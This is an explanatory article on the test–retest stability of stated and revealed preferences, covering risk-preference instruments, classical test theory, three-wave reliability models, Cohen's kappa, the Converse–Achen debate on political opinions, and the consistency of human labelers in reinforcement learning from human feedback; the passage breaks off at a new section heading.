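# Test–retest stability of stated and revealed preferences

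## What are stated and revealed preferences, and what does stability mean?

Test–retest stability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when researchers repeat it with the same people. How stable preferences are is an open question, partly because researchers can measure them in different ways, which may not be equally stable. A *stated preference* is what a person says they prefer or would do, when the answer has no consequences. A *revealed preference* is inferred from choices that do have consequences for the chooser. The idea comes from the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to base the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, because nobody could reliably measure the satisfaction they got from it. These choices can be *incentivized choices*, made in a laboratory or survey where the outcome can affect the participant's earnings, or *field behaviour*,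 which is what people do in ordinary life, such as buying, smoking or insuring a house.

A researcher can measure someone's willingness to take risks in several ways. She can ask for a self-rating, as the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, does on a scale from 0 (not at all willing to take risks) to 10 (very willing). She can offer a choice, with real money, between 100 euros for sure and an even chance of 200 euros or nothing. Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch (2017), in *Challenges in Research on Preferences and Personality Traits*, give both as typical instruments. She can also ask how many cigarettes the person smokes per day, on the reasoning that smokers accept a danger to their health in exchange for something they want now.

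Each of these instruments comes from a different research tradition. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk taking to 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin and sorted the measures into three families. Propensity measures are self-descriptions, like the 0–10 rating. Behavioural measures are choices in set tasks, like the lottery. Frequency measures are self-reports of how often people do something, like the cigarette count. These families do not exactly match the stated/revealed distinction, because a lottery choice with no real payout is a behavioural measure but yields a stated preference.

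### The case for paying and the case for asking

Many economists distrust the self-rating because someone who would like to seem bold can circle an 8 and lose nothing by it. *Measuring individual risk preferences*, an overview of the methods from IZA World of Labor, gives a similar example about altruism, in which a person may claim to be very generous on a ten-point scale but may give away little of an actual $100. In a paid lottery task, whoever takes the safer option gives up some expected winnings.

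Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, built the menu of lottery choices that many later experiments use. Each of its ten rows offers a safer lottery, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, the higher prize has a 10% chance in both lotteries, and that chance rises by 10 percentage points with each row, reaching 100% in the last. A person who cares only about the average payout picks the safer lottery four times and then switches, so more than four safe choices count as risk aversion. At the end, the experimenters draw one row at random, play the lottery the participant chose there, and pay the winnings.

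Holt and Laury also tested whether people choose differently when the money is real. When they multiplied the real prizes by 20, 84 of 150 participants became more cautious and only 20 became less so. When they multiplied hypothetical prizes by 20, 50 or 90, people chose much as they had for a few real dollars. Participants apparently did not foresee how careful they would be with large sums. This is probably the best evidence for the economist's position, although most sessions presented the tasks in a fixed order. Holt and Laury therefore ran the experiment again in 2005 without the fixed order.

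Payment seems to matter much less at the stakes that most experiments use. In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) gave four standard tasks to 1,727 private investors, professional investors and students, randomly assigning them to a flat fee or to additional payment by results. They found no systematic difference in choices in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, both using Holt and Laury's menu, students and professionals paid by results chose slightly more cautiously. This does not overturn the earlier result, because Hackethal and colleagues used only low and moderate stakes. Both experiments also compare payment conditions within a single session, so a retest would be needed to show whether payment makes each person's choices more or less stable from one month to the next. Payment could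 have that effect without changing the group's average choice.

Psychologists who defend the self-rating reply that people have evidence about themselves that a ten-row menu cannot collect. Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, asked 3,493 people in Germany for the 0–10 rating and then asked what they had been thinking about. Respondents wrote about investments, relationships, traffic and careers. Where they described codeable risks, 53% clearly mentioned risks they had taken and only 2% mentioned risks they had avoided. On this view, a self-rating summarizes many consequential choices, some with stakes no laboratory could offer. The person also knows the reasons for those choices. An observer who sees a man ride a motorbike through a storm cannot tell whether he enjoys it, regrets it, had no other way home, or rides so well that the danger is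 slight.

It is less clear how much the rating depends on such memories. Arslan and colleagues had coders read the written explanations and guess each writer's rating. The guesses correlated with the actual ratings at 0.27, so the explanations contain only modest information about the rating.

Even honest self-ratings can be hard to compare because, as Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch point out, people may use different reference points on the same scale. A mountaineer's 5 and an accountant's 5 may then stand for different appetites for risk. Paid tasks reduce this problem because everyone faces the same amounts of money, but according to IZA World of Labor, people with less schooling can find them confusing. Frey and colleagues note that economists usually use "risk" to mean variance in monetary outcomes, whereas psychologists and clinicians often use it to mean behaviour with potentially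 harmful consequences. A heavy smoker who always takes the sure 100 euros is therefore not necessarily inconsistent.

The cigarette count has features of both stated and revealed preferences. It is a self-report, so a respondent can misremember or shade the answer, but it concerns specific conduct that someone else could in principle observe, as the revealed-preference tradition requires. The count also reflects opportunity as well as preference, just as someone who lives far from any mountain will report little skiing, whatever their taste for it. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, observe that typically only behavioural measures remove differences in people's opportunity to take risks, because everyone gets the same task.

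Propensity and frequency can also be hard to separate. Questionnaires often ask how likely respondents would be to do something like white-water rafting, and the answer reflects both how much they like danger and what they expect they would do. The January 2026 study *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* avoids this by asking people how attracted they are to risks in a given area of life and treating how often they take such risks separately.

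### What a retest measures

In a test–retest study, researchers give the same people the same instrument on two occasions and compare the results. Frey and colleagues, for instance, retested 109 of their 1,507 participants after six months. Researchers usually summarize the results with the test–retest correlation, which is the correlation between people's scores on the two occasions. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores fall exactly on an upward-sloping straight line, and a correlation of 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

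Researchers choose the interval between tests, and their choice affects the result. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* describes 7 to 14 days as the usual interval and treats a correlation of 0.8 as good support for a measure, while Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch mention 0.7 as a possible cut-off. These thresholds are conventions, and they matter less than whether the people themselves changed between tests. Using the correlation to judge the instrument requires assuming that they did not, an assumption that Golsteyn and Schildberg-Hörisch say researchers often overlook. It is usually plausible over two weeks but may not be over five years, when a low correlation could come from *drift*, meaning real change in what the instrument measures, as well as from random error.

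The word "stable" also covers several different claims. Mean-level stability holds when the average of a group stays the same. Rank-order stability holds when people keep their positions relative to one another, so that the boldest person in the first round is still the boldest in the second. Individual stability holds when each person gives the same answer again. Three people who rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 are enough to pull these apart:

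| | First rating | Second rating, case 1 | Second rating, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Group average | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Test–retest correlation | | −1 | 1 |

In case 1, the average stays the same, but Anna and Carla have swapped places, which reverses the ranking. A pollster who published only the average would report perfect stability. In case 2, everyone has become more cautious by two points. No one repeats their answer and the average falls, but the ranking stays the same and the correlation is perfect.

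A milder version of the first case occurs in real data. Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, followed a panel through three waves between 2013 and 2015 and found that six measures were remarkably stable in the aggregate but significantly unstable for individuals. The second case resembles what psychologists expect of a trait. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, draw a comparison with intelligence, where people of the same age largely keep their rank order over decades even though abilities such as reasoning decline considerably with age.

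Economists have traditionally made the strictest claim, which is that tastes stay fixed and behaviour changes because prices, incomes or other constraints change. George Stigler and Gary Becker made this view famous in 1977. It implies that if a person's measured preference changes while incentives and constraints do not, the change must be noise. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) concludes in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?* that the evidence does not fit perfect stability, and proposes that economists adopt the psychologists' rank-order definition.

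The right definition of stability depends on the purpose. A government that sets safety rules for a whole population may need only a stable average. A psychologist who wants to know which teenagers will take more risks than their peers needs a stable ranking. An adviser, human or artificial, who acts for one client over many years needs that client's own answer to stay the same, which neither a stable average nor a high correlation guarantees.

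### Stability and validity

A measure can have perfect test–retest stability without being valid. A stopped clock, for example, gives the same reading every time but is useless for telling the time. Validity is the extent to which an instrument measures what its users think it measures. Researchers usually assess it in two ways. *Convergent validity* is the extent to which different measures of the same supposed preference agree, and *predictive validity* is how well a measure forecasts later behaviour or outcomes.

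A preference measure can give stable results without measuring the preference accurately. A respondent who finds the risk question tiresome and always answers 5 will be perfectly consistent. So will a smoker who reports twenty cigarettes a day in both January and July, although the number may reflect nicotine dependence more than appetite for risk. A mountaineer who compares herself with other mountaineers on both occasions will also answer 5 each time, even though the comparison makes her seem less willing to take risks than she is.

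Poor repeatability limits how valid a measure can be, because answers given purely by chance could not agree with other measures or predict anything. Good repeatability removes that limit but does not make a measure valid. So if self-ratings repeated better than lottery choices, or the other way round, that alone would not settle which comes closer to what a person wants.

### Learning from human feedback

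Developers of AI systems face the same measurement problem when they train a language model to give responses that people like. Nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a response, so developers use human preference data as a proxy, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *labeler*, a person who rates or compares AI outputs, typically reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives each response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. In the most common version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model turns the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two responses into a probability that A is the preferred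 one, $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training raises this probability for the response the labeler picked. Usually each labeler judges a given pair only once, so the data don't show whether the same person would pick the same response next week.

These comparisons resemble the economist's choice tasks, but by the definitions above they normally express stated preferences, because the labeler does not earn more or less by choosing A over B. The complaint about cheap talk therefore applies, as does the psychologist's reply that people may know what they like. Retests could help settle how far each is right, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the more widely used datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

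If two labelers disagree and each has answered only once, it is hard to tell whether they want different things from a response or whether one of them clicked carelessly and would choose differently tomorrow. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark for robots that act on their own initiative around people, shows every participant the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios twice and gives more weight to participants whose answers repeat. This protects against careless answers, but it cannot detect a labeler who consistently applies the wrong criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and who may therefore repeat every judgment without measuring what the developers intended.

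For labelers, the relevant kind of stability is individual stability, meaning that the same person gives the same answers again, because a reward model learns from particular answers and not from a labeler's rank among other labelers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, while random choices would have matched about half the time.

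## How can noise be told apart from a change of preference?

When someone gives a different answer on a retest, their preference may have changed, or one of the two answers may have measured it inaccurately. Researchers can't tell which happened from the two answers alone, so they have to make assumptions about how error and real change behave over time. They usually take these assumptions from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for scoring tests.

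### The true-score model

Classical test theory treats every score $X$ as the sum of a true value $T$ and a random error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, applies this model to survey answers. A person's true value is the average answer they would give if they were asked the same question over and over and forgot each answer before giving the next. The error is whatever pushes an answer above or below that average, such as a misread word or a bad morning. The model assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to the true value and to each other.

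The word "true" is a little misleading here. If a respondent misreads the question the same way every time, the misreading shifts the average answer and so becomes part of the true value. The same happens when a labeler always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

Because the error is unrelated to the true value, the variance of the scores is the sum of the two variances. Reliability is the share that comes from the true values:

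$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(T) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

Suppose that true values on the 0–10 risk question have a variance of 3 in the general population and that error adds 2. Reliability is then 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. Among mountaineers, whose true values might have a variance of only 1, the same question with the same amount of error has a reliability of 1/(1 + 2), or about 0.33. A question's reliability therefore depends on the population answering it.

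Now suppose that researchers ask the question twice. The errors on the two occasions are unrelated, so any correlation between the two sets of scores must come from the true values. If reliability is the same both times, the test–retest correlation is

$$r_{12} = \rho \times s_{12}$$

where $s_{12}$ is the correlation between people's true values on the two occasions, or true stability for short. A retest correlation of 0.5 could mean that reliability is 0.5 and nobody's preference has moved relative to anyone else's. It could also mean that the measurement is perfect and true stability is 0.5, or that both are about 0.71. With two waves of data there is no way to choose between these, as Zaller and Feldman (1992) point out for political surveys. Researchers who retest after only two weeks usually assume that true stability is 1.

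### What a third wave adds

In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed how to separate reliability from stability with three waves of measurements. Measurement error lowers the correlation between any two waves by the same factor, whether they are a month or ten years apart. Changes in preference accumulate, so the first and third waves should correlate less strongly than neighbouring waves do.

Suppose that a person's true value at each wave depends on the one before it and on new influences, but not on anything earlier. True stability from the first wave to the third is then the product of the two shorter stabilities, which gives three equations:

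$$r_{12} = \rho\, s_{12}, \qquad r_{23} = \rho\, s_{23}, \qquad r_{13} = \rho\, s_{12}\, s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels both stabilities:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

Dividing $r_{13}$ by $r_{23}$ gives $s_{12}$, and dividing $r_{13}$ by $r_{12}$ gives $s_{23}$. In each row of the following table, neighbouring waves correlate at 0.5, so a researcher with only two waves could not tell the rows apart.

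| Correlation of waves 1 and 3 | Reliability | True stability per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the correlation hardly falls when the interval doubles, so most of the instability must be error. In the bottom row, the correlation halves again, as it would if the measurement were perfect and only the preference changed.

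*Assessing and relaxing assumptions in quasi-simplex models* (Cernat, Lugtig and colleagues, 2014) describes this method's assumptions. Heise assumed equal reliability at every wave. A 1970 version assumes equal error variance instead, and the two give identical results as long as the spread of scores stays the same across waves.

The assumption that errors are unrelated fails if people remember what they said last time. If memory raises the correlation between neighbouring waves in the middle row of the table from 0.5 to 0.55 but has faded by the third wave, the formula gives a reliability of 0.67 instead of 0.56 and a true stability of 0.82 instead of 0.9. Memory makes the question seem more reliable, and people's preferences less stable, than they are. Cernat and colleagues find the same pattern of bias. With a year or more between waves, memory is probably a minor problem.

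The assumption about how true values change can fail too. A man who loses his job before the second wave may truly become more cautious that year, then return to his earlier preferences by the third. His first and third answers then match each other better than either matches the second, and the formula counts his cautious year as error. Coenders, Saris and colleagues show in *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* (1999) that even minor violations of this assumption can bias the estimate badly. Someone looking for lasting preferences may still be content to treat a passing state as noise.

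Coenders and colleagues also find that the estimates can be very imprecise, especially when true stability is low. The table shows why. If sampling error moves the correlation of 0.45 in the middle row up or down by 0.05, the estimated reliability ranges from 0.50 to 0.63. The same error in the bottom row gives a range of 0.83 to 1.25, although reliability cannot exceed 1.

In practice the assumptions may hold better than this suggests. Cernat and colleagues relaxed several of them in turn, using five-wave stretches of the British Household Panel Survey. This seldom improved the model or changed the conclusion, although a violated assumption did change the result in four of the 22 cases. They needed more than three waves because three waves give only three correlations, which are just enough to estimate the model's three unknowns but not to test the model as well. With many waves, researchers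 can fit a curve of retest correlation against interval, as some have done for risk measures. *Stability coefficients in longitudinal studies* (1993) shows that an exponential curve of this kind is equivalent to the same model with constant reliability.

Estimates from such models show roughly how much noise is normal. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* (Antoun and Cernat, 2026) fitted five-wave models to household panels in seven countries. Reliability was about 0.94 for factual questions, such as how many people live in the household, and about 0.77 for self-assessments, such as satisfaction with life. *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, which used three-wave panels in the United States, also found that questions about demographic and religious facts are generally more reliable than subjective ones. So if a survey asks people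 twice how satisfied they are and their answers correlate at 0.77, their relative satisfaction may not have changed at all.

### Weaker correlations, and averaging as a remedy

Error also weakens the correlation between two different measures, which matters for convergent and predictive validity. Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904, and *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability* presents it as the attenuation of a true relationship by the errors on either side:

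$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y} \times \sqrt{\rho_X\, \rho_Y}$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the correlation researchers observe between the two measures, and $r_{T_X T_Y}$ is the correlation between the true values. Suppose a self-rating with a reliability of 0.8 and a lottery task with a reliability of 0.25 reflect the same preference, so their true values correlate perfectly. Apart from sampling error, the two measures will correlate at $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.45. If researchers instead observed a correlation of 0.3, they could divide it by 0.45 and estimate that the true values correlate at 0.67.

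This correction is accurate only if the reliabilities used in it are accurate. A five-year retest correlation reflects drift in preferences as well as measurement error, so using it as the reliability makes the divisor too small and the corrected correlation too high. The correction also applies to a group and doesn't show where any particular person's true value lies.

Revelle and Condon warn in *Reliability* that low reliability can produce regression artifacts, one of which is easy to mistake for a change of preference. People with very high scores tend to have had upward errors, and on a retest their new errors are as likely to be downward as upward. If reliability is 0.5 and nobody's true value changes, people who score four points above the average on the first test will score, on average, only about two points above it on the second. A researcher who retested only the participants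 with the highest boldness scores could therefore wrongly conclude that they had become less bold.

Averaging several measurements reduces the error. When researchers average $k$ independent measurements of the same true value, the variance of the true values stays the same and the error variance falls to $1/k$ of what it was. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

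$$\rho_k = \frac{k\,\rho}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

A task with a reliability of 0.25 has three times as much error variance as true variance. If a participant does it five times, the average has an error variance of 3/5 of the true variance and a reliability of 1/1.6, or about 0.63. Four repeats give only 0.57, so it takes about five to exceed 0.6. Ten repeats give 0.77.

For averaging to reduce noise, the repeats have to be independent, which is hard to arrange. A participant who does five lottery tasks in one sitting may be in the same mood throughout or may have misunderstood the instructions from the start, and averaging won't remove the effect of either. If the tasks look alike, she may copy her first answer. Spreading the tasks over several years would reduce these problems but would also average over real changes in her preference.

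### Choices between two options

Labelers and participants in lottery experiments often choose between two options, and here it is easier to think of a probability than of a true value plus an error. Suppose that someone picks option A with probability $p$ every time, and that each choice is independent of the last. They pick A twice with probability $p^2$ and B twice with probability $(1-p)^2$. Their self-agreement, the chance of giving the same answer both times, is therefore

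$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

| Chance of picking A | Self-agreement |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 90.5% |

Someone who chooses A nine times out of ten will make a different choice in almost a fifth of retests, even if their preference hasn't changed.

Different patterns of behaviour can also produce the same average rate of self-agreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that participants gave the same answer in 68% of comparisons when asked again after three days. That rate would fit people who pick their favourite 80% of the time in every comparison, or people who have a firm favourite in 36% of comparisons and toss a coin in the other 64%. It would also fit people who were certain of every answer on the first day and then changed their minds about 32% of them. Drift and noise are therefore as hard to separate here as in a two-wave correlation.

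Some self-agreement is also worthless. Suppose that a bored labeler clicks on the left-hand response 80% of the time without reading anything. On a retest with the same layout she will agree with herself 68% of the time, just like the attentive participants. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

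The expected agreement is how often the answers would match if those on the two occasions were unrelated but each option kept its overall share. For the bored labeler it is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, which equals her observed agreement, so her kappa is 0. Someone who also repeats 68% of her answers but picks left and right equally often has an expected agreement of 50% and a kappa of 0.36. When the shares are the same on both occasions, kappa equals the correlation between the two sets of answers coded as 0 and 1, so it is comparable to an ordinary retest correlation.

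Kappa can be low even when agreement is high if one option is much more popular than the other. If a labeler rightly approves 95% of responses on both occasions and agrees with herself 95% of the time, her kappa is only 0.47, because chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. Comparing kappas between tasks is therefore risky when the balance of answers differs.

### The dispute over political opinions

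Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about what the noise in people's answers means. In 1964 Philip Converse reported on a panel of Americans who had answered the same policy questions about every two years over a four-year period. On a typical question, only about 65% of people took the same side two times in a row, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by tossing a coin. If opinion was evenly split, that is a kappa of 0.3.

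Converse also noticed that people's first-wave answers predicted their third-wave answers about as well as their second-wave answers did. In Heise's terms, $r_{13}$ was about as high as $r_{23}$, which implies that true stability was close to 1 and nearly all the instability was noise. So there was little sign that Americans were gradually changing their minds, but Converse still had to explain why their answers were so noisy.

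Converse proposed that the public consists of people with a firm opinion, who always give the same answer, and people with no opinion, who answer more or less at random because an interviewer has asked. Answers of the second kind became known as *non-attitudes*, and AI labelers could give them too. The model fitted almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted other questions somewhat less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed sides.

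Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), blamed the questions instead. He estimated how much error comes from vague questions and response categories, applied the estimates to Converse's case, and found that this vagueness explained nearly all of the inconsistency. Someone with a settled view of public housing may still waver when a question combines it with electricity, or when choosing between "agree" and "agree strongly". The dispute mattered because it is unclear what elected politicians are supposed to represent if most voters have no opinions on policy.

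Converse's and Achen's explanations are hard to tell apart because they can predict the same results. If 30% of people have fixed opinions and 70% choose between two answers at random, 65% will give the same answer twice, which matches Converse's figure of 13 in 20. But 65% will also do so if everyone has a view and expresses it correctly 77% of the time. A third wave of the survey is little help, because in both cases 47.5% of people would give the same answer three times. The predictions first differ at a fourth wave, when the figures are 39% and 36%. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, cite analyses of four-wave panels that fit Converse's account better than Achen's.

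In 2008, Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported Achen's view using the logic of the Spearman–Brown formula. They averaged people's answers to many questions on the same broad issue and found that the averages were much more stable than the single answers. They concluded that most citizens hold stable opinions, at least on broad issues, but that single questions measure them poorly. *Static stability and evolving constraint* reports similar stability in panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, using a statistical model that accounts for question format effects and random error.

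Freeder and colleagues object that averaging reduces random noise from any source, not only from bad questions. Zaller and Feldman had argued that many people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Such a person's average over ten questions would also be steadier than any single answer, even though she has no settled opinion for the questions to distort. The same objection applies to three-wave models, which put all random variation into the error term, whether it comes from the question or the respondent.

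Comparing groups of people who answered the same questions is more informative. If vague wording is the problem, it should affect everyone about equally, whereas non-attitudes should be most common among people who know little about the issue. Researchers had tried this before using general tests of political knowledge, with mixed results. In an American panel from 1972 to 1976, Freeder and colleagues found that people's economic views in the two years correlated at 0.57 in the least knowledgeable fifth and 0.67 in the most knowledgeable, a small difference.

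They then tried a narrower measure of knowledge, whether respondents could say which presidential candidate stood further to the left on each issue. The correlation was 0.88 among people who got this right on all four economic issues in both waves, and 0.36 among people who got it right on none. Only 8% of respondents were in the first group, while 35% were in the second. These correlations are between averages of four questions, so they already apply the remedy that Ansolabehere and colleagues recommend, which is to average several questions. Across six American and British panels with four-question scales, the correlations averaged 0.82 for the well-informed group and 0.34 for the uninformed group.

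These differences could arise even if everyone's answers contained the same amount of error. Well-informed people tend to have more extreme views, so their true values are more spread out, which raises reliability, as in the comparison of the general population with the mountaineers. Freeder and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with measures that do not depend on the spread, such as whether people stayed on the same side of the scale, and got similar results. They also compared each respondent's answers across issues. The same person was more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew the candidates' positions on it, so the result cannot just reflect some people paying more attention to surveys than others.

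Two findings noted by Freeder and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that vague questions cause nearly all the instability. Political elites give much more stable answers than the public to identical questions, and answers to a single question about party identification can be as stable as scores on a scale of 25 policy questions. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

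Achen's side can still claim that a single question makes people look more fickle than they are. In the 1972–76 panel, averaging four economic questions instead of using one raised the correlation from 0.43 to 0.61. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.75 for four interchangeable questions. The increase was smaller presumably because questions about health insurance and aid to minorities, for example, do not measure quite the same opinion. In addition, people who cannot place the candidates have moderately stable views on some subjects, such as abortion.

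Stable answers also do not necessarily show what Converse took them to show. Freeder and colleagues find that knowing the candidates' positions is associated with stable views mainly among people who agree with their own party. Some of these people may have thought about the issue and chosen the party accordingly, while others may have learned the party's position and now repeat it. Freeder and colleagues leave open how many are in each group. Respondents who repeat the party line would have a retest correlation close to 1 as long as the party kept its position.

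The uninformed group does not quite match Converse's description either. People who answer purely at random would show a correlation of zero however many questions researchers averaged, but this group's correlation was 0.36. The group may include a few people with firm opinions, but it seems more likely that many of its members lean to one side, but too weakly to give the same answer every time.

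## Which repeats better, what people say or what they choose for money?

People's ratings of their own willingness to take risks repeat better than their choices in set tasks. Payment may explain little of this difference, because self-ratings and paid lotteries differ in many other ways. There is less evidence on patience and generosity, and some of it suggests that choices repeat better.

### Thirty-nine measures, six months apart

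Frey and colleagues made the most direct comparison, because the same people completed every measure. Each participant spent a day in a laboratory. Questionnaires produced 22 propensity scores and 8 frequency scores, and eight behavioural tasks produced nine more scores. In one task, participants decided how far to pump up a simulated balloon. Seven of the eight tasks involved real money. Participants in Berlin started with a 10-euro bonus on top of a fixed fee, and the outcome of one randomly chosen task could at most double the bonus or reduce it to zero.

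Six months later, 109 of the Berlin participants completed the measures again.

| Type of measure | Number of scores | Average test–retest correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 22 | 0.68 | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Frequency | 8 | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| Behavioural | 9 | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.63 |

The propensity measures scored 0.22 higher than the behavioural ones, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.39, so the difference is probably real but could be small. The frequency measures scored 0.19 higher, but this difference is less certain because its interval, from −0.02 to 0.40, includes zero. Frey and colleagues also checked whether the propensity measures had done well only because most people gave the same answer. They found that, relative to the average score, scores varied about as much on the propensity measures as on the behavioural ones.

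Frey and colleagues used factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measures by a few underlying dimensions. They found a general factor, R, that many of the propensity and frequency measures share. Its test–retest correlation was 0.85, the second highest among all the measures and factors. It would be unfair to compare this figure with that of a single task, because combining many scores averages out some of their errors. But combining scores does not always help much, since another factor, which combined several lottery tasks, was not substantially more stable than the tasks themselves.

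The general factor explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks, so the stable part was something that people's self-reports have in common. An economist who trusts only paid choices could accept the figure of 0.85 and still doubt that it measures a preference for risk.

### Retests over months and years

A sample of 109 young adults in one city is small, and six months is short compared with the decades that an insurance policy or a pension might last. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore collected existing data from 33 long-running panels, with 358 measures of risk preference and 579,114 respondents. They calculated 74,264 test–retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years.

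To compare retests made after different intervals, they fitted a curve with three parameters. In slightly rearranged form, it is

$$r(t) = \rho\,\bigl[1 - c\,(1 - s^{t})\bigr]$$

Here $r(t)$ is the expected correlation after $t$ years, and $\rho$ is the reliability. The parameter $c$ is the share of the reliable variation that can change over time, and $s$ is the stability of that part from one year to the next. The correlation equals $\rho$ when $t$ is zero and falls towards $\rho(1-c)$ as $t$ grows, because $s^t$ shrinks from 1 towards zero. Part of the preference can therefore last indefinitely, whereas in Heise's model the correlation would eventually reach zero if preferences kept changing.

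The next table shows the curve for two measures that differ only in reliability. In both, 40% of the reliable variation can change, and the changeable part has a yearly stability of 0.7. The 40% and 0.7 are invented for illustration.

| Reliability | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

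The less reliable measure's correlation falls by only 0.10 in total while the other's falls by 0.24, although the underlying preferences change equally fast. A flat curve can therefore mean that the correlation was low to begin with. Similarly, Bagaïni and colleagues found in the real data that correlations fell less over time for behavioural measures than for the other two types, but the estimates of change itself were comparable for all three. The types differed mainly in how much random error they contained.

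| Type of measure | Average reliability | 95% interval | Least reliable domain | Most reliable domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52 to 0.70 | Occupational, 0.52 | Recreational, 0.66 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | Ethical, 0.18 | Smoking, 0.91 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.17 to 0.34 | Insurance, 0.21 | Investment, 0.33 |

Even the least reliable propensity domain is much more reliable than the most reliable behavioural domain. The average for frequency measures is much less informative, because reliability varies so much by activity. Reports of smoking are among the most repeatable answers in the data set, perhaps partly because of addiction, while reports of unethical conduct are less reliable than the average behavioural task. For someone choosing a frequency measure, the figure for that particular activity is more useful than the average.

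The tasks did badly even though most of them combine several choices, and Bagaïni and colleagues confirm that measures with several items are considerably more reliable. Most of the propensity and frequency measures consist of one question, yet a single self-rating typically repeated better than a series of choices.

However, only 1,674 of the 74,264 correlations, or about 2%, come from behavioural measures, and those retests tended to cover shorter intervals. The type of measure explained only 4.2% of the variation among all the correlations, compared with 13.5% for the domain and 18.8% for the panel that the data came from. Behavioural measures supplied too few of the correlations to explain much of the total variation, but the large effect of the panel suggests that none of these averages is a fixed property of a question.

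Propensity measures were most stable in middle age, as psychologists also find for major personality traits, while the stability of the behavioural measures did not vary noticeably with age. Overall, the self-reports of risk taking were somewhat less stable than personality questionnaires, and the behavioural measures were less reliable than even questionnaires about people's emotions.

### How 0.46 and 0.25 can both be right

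The two figures for behavioural measures, 0.46 from Frey and colleagues and 0.25 from Bagaïni and colleagues, look inconsistent. Drift cannot explain the gap. The 0.46 is a correlation over six months, which drift would lower, while the 0.25 is a reliability from a model that removes drift. If the tasks and participants had been the same, Bagaïni and colleagues' figure should have been higher than Frey and colleagues'.

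The laboratory tasks were probably better. Frey and colleagues' participants worked in private cubicles for most of a day, with staff on hand to help. A household survey has to fit its tasks between questions about jobs, health and income. Making a task about two and a half times as long would raise its reliability from 0.25 to 0.46 by the Spearman–Brown formula, if the additional choices were independent. The participants also differed, since a general-population panel includes many people who find lottery tasks confusing.

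Bagaïni and colleagues also counted hypothetical tasks as behavioural, while almost all of Frey and colleagues' tasks involved money. This could explain part of the gap if payment makes people more consistent, but the evidence for that is weak. The uncertainty intervals also overlap, with the one around 0.46 reaching down to 0.29 and the one around 0.25 reaching up to 0.34, so the two results would not flatly contradict each other even without these differences. A researcher might reasonably hope for the higher figure from a long laboratory session, but should expect something closer to the lower one from a short task added to a survey.

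### Do they measure the same preference?

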